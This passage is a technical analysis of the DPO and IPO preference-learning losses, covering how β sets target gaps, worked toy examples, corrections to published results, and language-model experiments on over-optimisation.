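| 60% | 4.1 | 58-fold | 1.0 | 2.7-fold |
| 80% | 13.9 | about 1 million-fold | 3.0 | 20-fold |
| 99% | 46.0 | about 9 × 10^19 | 4.9 | 134-fold |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 5.0 | 148-fold |

When agreement rises from 99% to 100%, IPO's gap grows by 0.1 and DPO's becomes infinite. The two methods differ most on pairs that have only a few labels, all of which happen to agree, and these are also the pairs where sampling error harms DPO most.

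Sampling error remains under IPO. With a true preference of 80%, the gap should be 3.0, but a single label sets the target to 5 with a probability of 0.8 and to −5 with a probability of 0.2. A model that has to treat many similar pairs alike averages these targets and reaches the correct gap, 0.8 · 5 − 0.2 · 5 = 3.0. If the model memorises each pair instead, its gap is 5 or −5, and its odds are wrong by a factor of about 7 when the label agrees with the majority and about 3,000 when it does not. Both errors are finite, and a larger β shrinks them.

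Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that when every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, β controls how far both DPO and IPO move the policy from the reference model. A large β leaves the policy at the reference model, and a β near zero puts all the probability on one response. They also prove that when each prompt has only two responses and one label, β still gives this control in IPO but not in DPO. They add that DPO-trained models may still reflect the reference model in practice, and more so at larger β, which they attribute to implicit constraints during training.

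### A finite gap can still be very large

The target is inversely proportional to β. It is 0.5 at β = 1, which multiplies the odds by 1.6, and 5 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it is 50, which multiplies the odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. IPO with a small β can therefore make one response practically impossible relative to another, and as β approaches zero, the optimum of its objective puts all the probability on whichever response has the highest average win rate. But IPO makes the gap depend reliably on β, even when the labels are unanimous.

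In these figures, h is a sum over all the tokens of a response. Some implementations, including Hugging Face's TRL library, average over the tokens instead, so the same β gives a much larger total gap.

### What the gap measures

For DPO, σ(βh) estimates the share of people who prefer the chosen response. For a model trained with IPO, the same formula does not measure that share. At IPO's target, βh is always one half, so σ(βh) is 0.62 for every pair with one-sided labels, whether people would be unanimous or nearly evenly split. Repeated labels do not fix this, since the formula gives 0.57 when 80% of them agree. When there are only two possible responses, ½ + βh at IPO's optimum gives the correct share, 0.8.

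With more than two responses, even that conversion fails, because h reflects the difference between two average win rates, which depend on the other responses in the data. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds, 80% of people prefer A to B, and 99% prefer B to C. At β = 0.1, IPO's optimal gap between A and B is 3.0 if the data contain only those two in equal numbers, and 2.0 if all three responses are equally common. If 90% of the sampled responses are C, and A and B share the rest equally, the gap is 0.4, because A and B both beat C almost every time and so have nearly equal average win rates. DPO's optimal gap between A and B is 13.9 in all three cases.

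Chen and colleagues prove that sampling can change the order of the responses as well as the distance between them. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. When all three are sampled equally often, A's win rate is 0.57 and B's is 0.63, counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win. IPO therefore raises B more than A, although most people prefer A to B. If C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, and A and B are equally common, A has the higher win rate.

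Chen and colleagues show that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that IPO gives the highest probability to a response that beats every other, even when the reference model gives all responses equal probability. A distribution chosen to suit the preferences can guarantee this, but choosing it requires knowing something about them. For a class of preferences that includes all Bradley–Terry ones, IPO preserves the order under any sampling distribution. Whether the reversal in the example is an error depends on the aim, because B does win more often against the sampled responses, which is what IPO's objective rewards.

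### The costs of one target for every pair

With one label per pair, IPO sets the same target for correcting a dangerous medical error as for slightly improving the wording. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, compares this target with the true difference in reward under Bradley–Terry. IPO's target for βh is 0.5, which corresponds to 62% agreement. If 55% of people agree on a pair, the true difference is 0.2, so the target is two and a half times as large. If 95% agree, the true difference is 2.9, and the target is about a sixth of that. Rho argues that this uniform regularisation can be too conservative on informative pairs, and proposes adaptive margins based on a separate reward model.

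The criticism also applies to DPO, which cannot distinguish the two pairs from single labels and gives both an infinite target. To treat them differently, a method needs repeated labels, a reward model or generalisation from similar pairs.

A second drawback is that IPO penalizes gaps above the target. At β = 0.1, a pair with h = 10 has a loss of 25, the same as a pair with h = 0, on which the model has learned nothing. This does little harm if the model can adjust each gap separately. But when pairs share parameters, the penalty on an easy pair can interfere with learning a hard one.

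IPO's fixed target can make a policy misrank a pair that it could have ranked correctly. For example, a policy might have two weights, a and b, and four training pairs with gaps of 10a, b, b and a − b. Setting a = 10 and b = 5 ranks all four pairs correctly, with gaps of 100, 5, 5 and 5. But the first gap is 95 above the target of 5, and the squared loss penalises it heavily. The IPO optimum is a = 0.56 and b = 1.85, which gives gaps of 5.6, 1.9, 1.9 and −1.3, so the fourth pair is ranked in the wrong order. DPO would eventually rank all four correctly, since the data are linearly separable, but its gaps would never stop growing.

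Changing β does not correct the ranking. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the closed-form solution for log-linear policies, in which β appears only in an overall factor of 1/(2β), so halving β doubles every gap, including the negative one. A language model with far more parameters than pairs may avoid this conflict on its training data by fitting each gap separately.

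When the same responses appear in several pairs, even a model with unlimited parameters may be unable to put every gap on target. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, so the three gaps can't all be 5, the target at β = 0.1. The loss is lowest when the gap between A and C is 6.7 and the other two are 3.3 each.

IPO and DPO both measure every gap relative to the reference model, which creates another problem. Suppose the reference already favours the chosen response by 148 to 1. At the start of training h is still 0, so IPO at β = 0.1 pushes the odds to about 22,000 to 1. Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this problem, under mild assumptions, for a family of losses that includes both DPO and IPO. If the trained policy moves closer to the ideal on prompts where the reference is poor, it must move away from the ideal on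 prompts where the reference was already perfect.

How much this matters depends on the definition of ideal. For Hu and colleagues, an ideal policy writes responses in proportion to how strongly people prefer them, which keeps some variety. For a developer who wants the highest win rate, moving further towards the preferred response may be an improvement. In either case, a bounded Ψ limits the size of the push, but the push still applies whether or not a prompt needs it.

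### Two conventions for the target

Papers scale β differently in IPO, so the same β can give targets that differ by a factor of two. The original target is h = 1/(2β), or βh = 1/2, and *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) also uses one half. Tang and colleagues write the loss as (βh − 1)², which puts the target at βh = 1. The two targets correspond to different label values in the regression, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss giving βh = 1, and +½ and −½ giving βh = 1/2.

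The forms also differ by constant factors, which change the size of the gradient but not the optimum. The table gives both at β = 0.1. For comparison, DPO's slope at the start of training has a size of 0.05.

| Loss for one pair | Source | Target for h | Size of the slope at h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β(h − 1/(2β))² | Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues | 5 | 1 |
| (h − 1/(2β))² | Calandriello and colleagues | 5 | 10 |
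| (βh − 1/2)² | *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* | 5 | 0.1 |
| (βh − 1)² | Tang and colleagues | 10 | 0.2 |

With plain gradient descent, a learning rate that suits one form can be a hundred times too large for another. Adam largely cancels such constant factors, but it does not change the target. At a reported β of 0.1, the target is 148-fold growth in the odds for the first three losses and 22,000-fold growth for the fourth. Setting β = 0.2 in the fourth gives the original target of 5. Chen and colleagues use β for the inverse of the usual coefficient, so their target is h = β/2, which equals 5 when β = 10.

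## Tests on problems with two to four possible answers

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on problems with no prompt and only a short list of possible answers, which the paper calls actions. The policy is a softmax over one adjustable score per action, and the reference model gives every action the same probability. IPO's optimum has a closed form. DPO's generally does not, but it is easy to compute numerically, so readers can check the reported results. Most of them hold, but two do not follow from the set-up the paper describes.

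### Two actions and a unanimous preference

If there are two actions, y1 and y2, and everyone prefers y1, DPO's optimum gives y1 probability 1 for every β. IPO's closed-form solution depends on each action's win rate against an opponent drawn at random from the two. Half the time y1 is compared with itself, which counts as half a win, so its win rate is 3/4 and y2's is 1/4. The optimal gap in log-probability is (3/4 − 1/4)/β = 1/(2β), and the probability of y1 is σ(1/(2β)). This is 0.993 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10.

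The uniform reference may make IPO look better here. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still rank it wrongly, if the reference favours the rejected response by more than the target gap. If the reference makes y2 twice as likely as y1, IPO at β = 1 raises the odds of y1 from 0.5 to 0.82. The policy then gives y2 with a probability of 55%, although nobody prefers it, whereas DPO would still converge to y1.

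### Three actions, each pair compared once

The next test used actual training on three sampled comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained the three scores for 18,000 steps with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.01 and with batches of nine comparisons drawn with replacement. They ran each setting with ten random seeds, and the 95% confidence intervals are barely visible on the plots. But every run used the same three labels, so the intervals show only that training is repeatable, and a different draw of labels could give a different policy.

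IPO's optimum comes from a small least-squares problem. Let u be the gap between a and b, v the gap between b and c, and T the target 1/(2β). The gap between a and c is u + v, so the loss is

(u − T)² + (v − T)² + (u + v − T)².

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 2u + v = 2T and u + 2v = 2T, so u = v = 2T/3 = 1/(3β). The closed-form solution gives the same values, since the win rates of the three actions are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so neighbouring rates differ by 1/3.

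The table gives the optimal policies for this case, for the two-action case and for a third case discussed below.

| Data | DPO, any β | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 always beats y2 | (1, 0) | (0.993, 0.007) | (0.62, 0.38) | (0.51, 0.49) |
| a beats b, b beats c, a beats c | (1, 0, 0) | (0.964, 0.034, 0.001) | (0.45, 0.32, 0.23) | (0.34, 0.33, 0.32) |
| a and b each beat the other once, a beats c | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.498, 0.498, 0.003) | (0.38, 0.38, 0.23) | (0.34, 0.34, 0.32) |

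At β = 0.1, IPO's policy for the ordered data is close to deterministic. Its KL divergence from the uniform reference is 0.94, and the maximum for three actions is log 3, or about 1.10. DPO and IPO look very different only at larger β.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that DPO converged to the deterministic policy for every β they tried. The loss does have its optimum there, but a run of 18,000 steps could not show convergence to it at very large β. For a to reach a probability of 0.99, its gap h over b must be about 4.6. At β = 10, this makes βh = 46, where the gradient is around 10^(−19), eleven orders of magnitude below the constant that Adam usually adds to its divisor. Training would stall well before that point, while b still had a noticeable probability.

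If raters are indifferent and each of the three labels is a coin flip, six of the eight equally likely outcomes form a consistent ranking. In those six cases, DPO's optimum is a deterministic policy whose favoured action was chosen by chance. The other two outcomes are cycles, for which the uniform policy is optimal under both DPO and IPO.

### An action that never wins

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also tested for the opposite error, ruling out an action on little evidence. Their dataset had two comparisons between actions a and b, with each winning once, and none involving a third action, c. They report that DPO ignored the reference model however large β was, while IPO's effect on c depended on β.

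These results do not follow from the losses. In a softmax policy, log(π(a)/π(b)) is the score of a minus the score of b. Neither loss includes the score of c, so its gradient is zero and Adam does not change it. The two labels also cancel, so the optimal gap between the scores of a and b is zero under both methods. The policy therefore starts at an optimum, where the probability of c is one third.

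Random batches can disturb this slightly. A batch of nine cannot contain equal numbers of the two comparisons, so each step moves the scores of a and b by equal amounts in opposite directions. Even a gap of 1 between them would lower the probability of c only from 0.333 to 0.307.

The surrounding discussion is about actions with no recorded wins, so the most likely explanation is that the dataset actually used contained a defeat for c. The authors released no source code, so readers cannot confirm this.

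Adding one comparison in which a beats c repairs the example. DPO's loss still keeps a and b level, but it keeps falling as the gap between a and c widens, so the policy tends to (0.5, 0.5, 0) for every β. Under IPO the gap between a and b is 0 and that between a and c is 1/(2β), which gives c a probability of

1/(1 + 2e^(1/(2β))).

This probability is 0.23 at β = 1, but 0.003 at β = 0.1, about a hundredth of the reference probability, and below 10^(−11) at β = 0.02. The paper's claim that IPO does not exclude actions is right in the sense that the probability stays positive and a developer can raise it by raising β, but at a small β, one unlucky label still removes an action in practice.

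### Four actions with circular preferences

The last of the small tests used four actions with known preference probabilities. Each row below gives the share of people who prefer that action to the one in each column, followed by the sum of those shares. The last two columns give the optimal policies at β = 0.1, assuming pairs are sampled uniformly.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Total | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
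| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 | 0.117 | 0.0002 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 | 0.035 | 0.000001 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.064 | 0.00002 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 0.783 | 0.9998 |

The first three actions form a cycle, and y4 beats each of them 75% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 IPO favours y4 while DPO favours y1, and they attribute the DPO result to y1 beating y2 99% of the time. The calculation confirms their IPO result but contradicts their DPO result.

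DPO fits a Bradley–Terry model to the preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that such a fit, on uniformly sampled pairs, ranks the options by their average probability of winning, which voting theorists call the Borda count. This is because, at the optimum, each action's win probabilities under the fitted rewards must add up to the same total as its true ones. The fitted total rises with the action's reward, so y4, which has the highest total, gets the highest reward. Its fitted reward is 0.85 above that of y1, and dividing by β = 0.1 gives log-odds of 8.5, or odds of about 5,000 to 1, in favour of y4.

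The claim also fails under non-uniform sampling. Chen and colleagues derive the same condition for any distribution from which the two responses are drawn independently, with each opponent weighted by how often it is sampled. IPO ranks actions by the same weighted win rate, so with a uniform reference the two optimal policies put the actions in the same order. y1 would come first only if y2 made up more than 51% of the sampled responses, and IPO would then favour y1 as well.

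The log-odds objective that the paper associates with DPO does not produce the reported result either. The log-odds of y1 beating each of the other answers are 4.60, −1.10 and −1.10, which total 2.40, while those for y4 are 1.10 each, which total 3.30. For y1 to overtake y4 on this measure, its 0.99 probability of winning would have to be above 0.996. Stopping training early would not produce the result either, because at the uniform policy the gradient raises only y4's score. A small, unrepresentative sample of labels could produce it, as could comparing some pairs much more often than others. The paper does not specify the dataset for this test.

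DPO fails to control the distance from the reference as β grows only when the labels are one-sided, so a second claim by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, that it fails on this same matrix, also needs qualifying. Every probability in the matrix is strictly between 0 and 1, and DPO's optimal probability for y4 falls from 0.9998 at β = 0.1 to 0.50 at β = 1 and 0.27 at β = 10.

The remaining difference is one of degree. At β = 0.1, IPO's policy gives y4 78% of the probability and the three other actions 22% combined, while DPO's policy gives those three about 0.02%. DPO's policy gives y4 the same 78% when β is about 0.45.

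Under both DPO and IPO, a lopsided win over one action can make another action the most likely. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. Yet red has more pairwise votes in total, seven to blue's six, because everyone prefers it to green. With uniform sampling and β = 0.1, IPO's optimal policy makes red about twice as likely as blue, and DPO's makes it about 21 times as likely.

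### A thousand actions and no real preference

In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues scaled the problem up to 1,000 actions that raters like equally, and drew 1,000 comparisons at random. The correct policy is uniform, so everything a method learns from these labels is noise. Each action takes part in only two comparisons on average, so chance alone can make one look consistently better or worse. About 23% of actions will have at least one win and no losses, another 23% will have only losses, and roughly 14% will not appear at all.

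At small β, both methods ended far from the uniform policy. As β rose, IPO's policy moved close to uniform, while DPO's was still unaffected by the reference. At the lower values of β, DPO pushed some actions close to probability 1 and others to numerical zero, reported as e^(−57). That figure does not fit the described training. Sixty passes over 1,000 comparisons in batches of 90 come to about 670 steps, and Adam at a learning rate of 0.01 moves a score by roughly 0.01 per step. Such a run could lower an action's log-probability by about 14, but going from 1/1,000 to e^(−57) requires a fall of 50. The actual run was probably longer or differed in some other way. The result is still in the direction the formulas predict.

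They also varied the amount of data, using 100 actions and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. Both methods approached the uniform policy as comparisons accumulated, but IPO needed a fraction of the data that DPO did. This test measures how well each method resists noise, but it favours strong regularisation because the reference model is already the right answer. If the raters had held real preferences, staying close to the reference would also have been an error.

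### Where the optimum is and when training reaches it

The three-action test trained on 18,000 batches of nine comparisons, using each comparison about 54,000 times. Developers usually train a language model on its preference data for only a few passes, so how the model changes on the way to the optimum can matter more than the optimum itself.

On the ordered three-action data, that path passes through IPO's solution. If training uses the three comparisons equally, a's score rises, c's falls by the same amount and b's doesn't change. The gap between a and b therefore always equals the gap between b and c under DPO, as it does at IPO's optimum. Adam widens the gap between a and c by about 0.02 per step, so DPO matches IPO's optimum for the same β after roughly 35 steps at β = 1 and roughly 350 at β = 0.1. A developer who stopped there would find no difference between the methods. Gheshlaghi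 Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can curb DPO's overfitting.

In the small problems, every action also has its own score, so a label on one pair cannot change how the policy ranks two actions outside that pair. In a language model, an update that favours one response also changes the probabilities of similar responses to other prompts. The tests and the algebra together establish where each loss has its optimum, but they don't measure how far a language model with shared parameters moves towards it in a short training run. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that their experiments are enough to prove IPO better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences. They leave experiments on language models to future work.

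## Tests on language models

Experiments on language models have to show how far each loss moves the model in a realistic run, and whether moving further makes its answers worse.

### What a fair comparison has to match

The easiest test is to compare DPO and IPO at the same β, but the results are weak evidence about the losses themselves. At β = 0.1, the slope of DPO's loss is still three quarters of its initial size when the gap reaches IPO's target of 5. If DPO then produces worse answers, the cause could be the shape of its loss or a β that was too small for it.

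Developers can easily run this unequal comparison by accident. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a page of the TRL manual, gives β = 0.1 as the default for every loss, with a learning rate of 10^(−6) and three passes over the data. Changing only the loss setting, from "sigmoid" to "ipo", also changes the strength of the regularisation.

One way to compare the losses fairly is at equal KL divergence from the reference model. Researchers train with each loss at many values of β, save checkpoints during training and plot answer quality against divergence. If the curves coincide, the choice of loss only determines which point on the curve a given β produces. Another way is to tune each loss separately with the same number of trials and compare the best models. This shows which loss can produce the better model, but not how much tuning each one needed.

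A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 256 prompts, 2 points with 500 and 1 point with 2,000. Many reported differences between preference losses are of this size, which makes them hard to distinguish from noise.

### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

DPO and the derivation of IPO both use the summed log-probability of a whole response. But an earlier version of the manual for Hugging Face's TRL library describes the library's IPO loss as averaging over the tokens, and attributes this choice to the IPO paper. In January 2024 Hugging Face published a comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO (a method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad). Hugging Face had to rerun the IPO models after changing TRL's code from sums to averages.

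Averaging over tokens makes a large difference because the target 1/(2β) then applies to the gap per token, so the total gap at the target grows with response length. The table is calculated for responses of 200 tokens each.

| β | Total gap at the target, with sums | Total gap at the target, with averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 111 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 5 |

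A gap of 5 per token is also hard to reach by making the chosen response more likely, because no probability can exceed 1. If the reference model gives the tokens of the chosen response an average log-probability of −1, training can raise that average by at most 1. The average for the rejected response must then fall by at least 4, which makes its tokens about 55 times less probable on average.

Real runs stop far short of this. The more aggressive Hugging Face run described earlier, which used DPO, had an average total gap of about 20 on its evaluation pairs. For two 200-token responses, that is 0.1 per token. At this gap, the slope of the averaged IPO loss at β = 0.1 is still 98% of its initial size, while DPO's slope at the same β is down to about a quarter. Over the range that training covers, IPO therefore restrains the growth of the gap less than DPO does, despite its finite target.

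Hugging Face's comparison recipe, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, covers two models, Zephyr trained on UltraFeedback and OpenHermes 2.5 trained on OpenOrca. For each model and each of the three losses, it specifies ten values of β (0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1), all at one fixed learning rate. With averaging, even β = 0.9 sets a total target of 111 for 200-token responses, more than five times the gap in the aggressive DPO run. The grid can therefore be used to find the best of several loose settings, but not to test whether a target tight enough to restrain the model improves it.

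Averaging log-probabilities over tokens also changes which response the loss favours when the lengths differ. Suppose the log-probability of a 100-token chosen response rises by 10 and that of a 400-token rejected response rises by 20. The averaged gap rises by 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, which counts as progress. But the summed gap falls by 10, so the odds of writing the chosen response rather than the rejected one fall by a factor of about 22,000.

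The current manual equates β with the coefficient τ in the IPO paper and no longer mentions averaging, so developers have to check the code to know what a given β means. It also lists a sigmoid loss normalised by the number of tokens, which lets developers compare a log-sigmoid loss with a squared loss when both use averages.

### Over-optimisation in one pass over the data

The most detailed comparison of the two losses at several model sizes is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, starting with supervised fine-tuning on summaries. They then trained the models for one pass over 92,000 preference pairs, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method based on the hinge loss max(0, 1 − βh), with seven values of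 β for each.

GPT-4 Turbo compared summaries sampled for 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. The order within each pair was random, to cancel the judge's bias towards one position. GPT-4 Turbo also judged summaries from four intermediate checkpoints in the same way. The IPO loss in these runs was (βh − 1)², which doubles the original target for h.

All three losses over-optimised, with the win rate first rising and then falling as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. Runs with weak regularisation typically did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. With batches of 128 pairs, a full pass takes about 720 steps, so the best checkpoint in these runs came after about 180 steps, only 30 steps after the learning rate finished its warm-up.

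Summaries began to get worse a quarter of the way through the first pass, before the model had seen any pair twice. The decline therefore cannot come from fitting the same one-sided label repeatedly, as in the three-action test. Each batch in the first pass is new data, and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss over all such pairs. The lack of an optimum for a single pair may add to the damage in longer runs, but it cannot by itself explain such an early decline. Rafailov and colleagues look for the cause in how training shifts probability to responses outside the data.

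At the same β, IPO ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO and showed less over-optimisation. This is stronger evidence because the doubled target allowed IPO to move further from the reference model. The same ordering follows from the formulas for the two losses. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from the reference and deteriorated almost immediately under every loss, including IPO.

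SLiC behaved like DPO rather than IPO, even though its hinge loss has no slope once βh reaches 1, the same gap that IPO aims for. A finite stopping point is therefore not enough to explain IPO's behavior. The hinge loss keeps a constant slope until the target, whereas IPO's slope shrinks steadily as the gap approaches it, and IPO also reduces any gap that overshoots. In a model with shared parameters, updates for pairs still below the target can keep widening the gaps of pairs that have already reached it, and the hinge loss does nothing to reverse that.

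The researchers fitted the win rates with a formula that earlier work had used for RLHF. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, it reads

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d* = e^(a/b − 1), and the formula can then be rewritten as

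R(d)/R(d*) = (d/d*) · (1 − log(d/d*)).

If R is the improvement over the starting model, stopping at a quarter of the best KL divergence gives 85% of the best improvement. Going to four times the best divergence gives 61%, and at about 7.4 times the improvement is gone. Undershooting the best divergence therefore loses less improvement than overshooting it by the same factor. A developer who cannot tune β has some reason to prefer the loss that keeps the model closer to its starting point, even if both losses could reach the same best improvement.

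Holding a model close to the reference has a drawback, as DPO's implicit reward then tracks response length more closely. The researchers found this by sampling responses to held-out prompts and measuring how much of the variation in the reward a linear fit on response length could explain. Length also explained more of the variation in smaller models. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, relies on simple features such as length. Penalising length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

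Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether the usual training statistics predicted model quality. For DPO and SLiC, the share of held-out pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had almost no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss predicted the win rate no better. Ranking accuracy and loss therefore can't be used to determine which method trains models to write better answers.

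The evidence for IPO's advantage comes from one family of models and one task. The researchers repeated the experiment on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data with Gemma 2, a newer Google model with 2 billion parameters. They found over-optimisation again, but reported results only for DPO and SLiC. Each evaluation used 256 posts, so small differences between individual runs mean little. The general pattern is more reliable because it recurs across many runs and checkpoints.

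### Better answers at the same distance, or only a shorter distance

IPO's flat curve at 6.9 billion parameters could mean that IPO produces better summaries than DPO at the same KL divergence, or only that it stays in the KL range where neither method's performance has begun to decline. Experiments by Tang and colleagues favour the second explanation.

They also used a summarisation task, but used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to define quality, so they could score many checkpoints against a fixed standard. They trained with six losses, including the logistic loss of DPO, the squared loss of IPO in the form (βh − 1)² and the hinge loss of SLiC. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with an evaluation every 2,000. They varied β widely and used two learning rates.

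In plots of win rate against KL divergence, the curves for all six losses looked alike. Each rose and then fell, peaking at a similar height and a similar divergence. With a suitable β and stopping time, any of the losses could reach a given level of performance. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that IPO gives markedly better answers at equal divergence, at least for this task.

The squared loss performed best at a β of about 1, and most of the other losses at about 10. The expansion for small gaps predicts a ratio of only 2 between DPO and this form of IPO, so the observed ratio probably also reflects behavior at larger gaps, or a coarse grid of β values. The best β for DPO is less clear than the ratio suggests, because Tang and colleagues report that a β of about 1 worked best for DPO over the whole course of training.

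At small β, DPO and IPO produced nearly the same KL divergence, and IPO's squared loss kept the model closer to the reference only when β was large. The shapes of the losses explain much of this. At β = 0.01, this form of IPO has its target at h = 100, and the slope of DPO's loss has fallen by only a tenth at h = 20. While h stays well below these values, both slopes are nearly constant, and an optimiser such as Adam removes most of the difference in scale between them. The fixed target therefore restrains the model only if training brings h close to it.

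The truncated squared loss, max(0, 1 − βh)², one of the six losses tested, equals the squared loss below the target and is zero above it, so it never shrinks a gap that exceeds the target. It performed best at about the same β as the squared loss and kept the model about as close to the reference model. The hinge loss fell between these two and DPO. Together with the SLiC results on Pythia, this suggests that the gradual weakening of the push to widen the gap matters more than the penalty on gaps above the target. If so, IPO could drop that penalty, which can make it misrank pairs, and still restrain the model almost as well. Neither experiment was designed to test this, and their settings differ in many ways.

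The size of the gap on the training pairs and the distance from the reference model are different quantities. Tang and colleagues tracked both during training with the squared loss, measuring the first as half the average squared gap on pairs from the dataset and the second as the KL divergence. The two measures moved together when β was large, but the relation became unreliable when β was small. In the range where they moved together most closely, the gap measure rose from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30.

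Tang and colleagues describe the KL divergence as varying far more than the gap measure. Both grew a hundredfold, but their absolute sizes differ. A gap measure of 3 corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.5, which means the odds between two responses grew twelvefold. A KL divergence of 30 means that the log-probability of the model's own responses is on average 30 higher under the model than under the reference. A modest gap on the dataset's pairs can therefore accompany a much larger change in what the model writes.

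The difference is due to the source of the responses. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence has the form of a squared penalty on log-ratios, but with responses sampled from the model being trained. DPO and IPO apply their restraint to responses from a fixed dataset, so as the model moves away from that dataset, the restraint applies to text the model seldom writes.

### Updating the reference or the responses during training

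Online training addresses this problem by applying the squared loss to text that the model itself produces, so the loss constrains the model more like a KL penalty does. In the online version of IPO that Calandriello and colleagues studied, the current model writes both responses and a trained preference model picks the better one. Developers therefore need a preference model and fresh samples throughout training. If online IPO outperformed offline DPO, that would be only weak evidence about the effect of the squared loss, because the source of the responses differs too.

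Another variation keeps the dataset fixed and updates the reference model. TRL includes an option for this, taken from TR-DPO. With its default settings, the option replaces the reference every 512 steps with a weighted average of the current model's parameters (60%) and the old reference's (40%).

Updating the reference removes IPO's limit on the total gap. Suppose the policy is log-linear, so that mixing parameters mixes the gaps in the same proportions, and that training at β = 0.1 reaches the target gap of 5 before each update. The first update moves the reference's gap to 3. The target is still 5 above the reference, so training widens the gap from the original model to 8. Each later update adds another 3. After ten updates the gap is 35, and the odds have grown by a factor of about 10^15, compared with 148 under a fixed reference.

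Updating the reference also makes DPO's loss steeper again. A pair with h = 40 at β = 0.1 has a slope of only 0.018β. After the update, its gap relative to the new reference is 16 and its slope is 0.17β, about nine times as large. A comparison of the two losses with an updated reference should therefore measure the KL divergence from the original model, because the divergence from the latest reference can stay small while the model moves steadily away from the original.

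### Output quality after separate tuning

In their final comparison, Tang and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google language model, instead of their own preference model to judge 2,000 summaries from each trained model against those of a fixed opponent. The choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. All the losses did best at β between about 0.1 and 1, and their best results were similar.

Results on more recent models are much the same. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO and IPO with several other methods under one training procedure, starting each from a supervised fine-tuned model. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and the UltraFeedback preference data, and measured quality on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers to open-ended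 requests. The Reddit summarization experiments used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged 500 of the summaries.

For each method, the researchers tried every combination of at least six values of β and four learning rates. They report that after this tuning, the advantages claimed in earlier work often disappeared, and every method did about as well as DPO or worse. They also used Mistral 7B on the same general tasks, and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematical problems.

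Tuning on this scale answers the objection that DPO loses because β was badly chosen, but it also tends to inflate the best score. If all 24 settings were equally good and each win rate had a standard error of 2.2 points, the best observed win rate would be about 4 points too high on average. The comparison stays fair if every method has an equal grid, because all of them are exposed to the same error. The best scores are still likely to be too high unless researchers confirm them on fresh prompts, and a lead of 2 or 3 points for either loss would not be convincing.

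Gorbatovski and colleagues found that most of the differences in quality came from whether a loss was *pairwise* or *pointwise*, with the pairwise methods ahead. Pairwise losses depend only on the gap between the chosen and the rejected response, while pointwise losses push the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately. Since DPO and IPO are both pairwise, this result gives no reason to expect a large difference between them.

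The researchers also found that the methods differed mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model, and they describe Reddit summaries as relatively simple. Both 2024 comparisons of KL divergence and quality relied on Reddit summaries, which may partly explain why they found that the losses perform alike. The similar results on general instructions make this explanation less likely.

The four comparisons answer different questions because they match different things.

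| Comparison | Models and task | What it holds equal or tunes | Result for DPO and IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia 1B to 6.9B, Reddit summaries | The same β | IPO stays closer to the reference and declines less |
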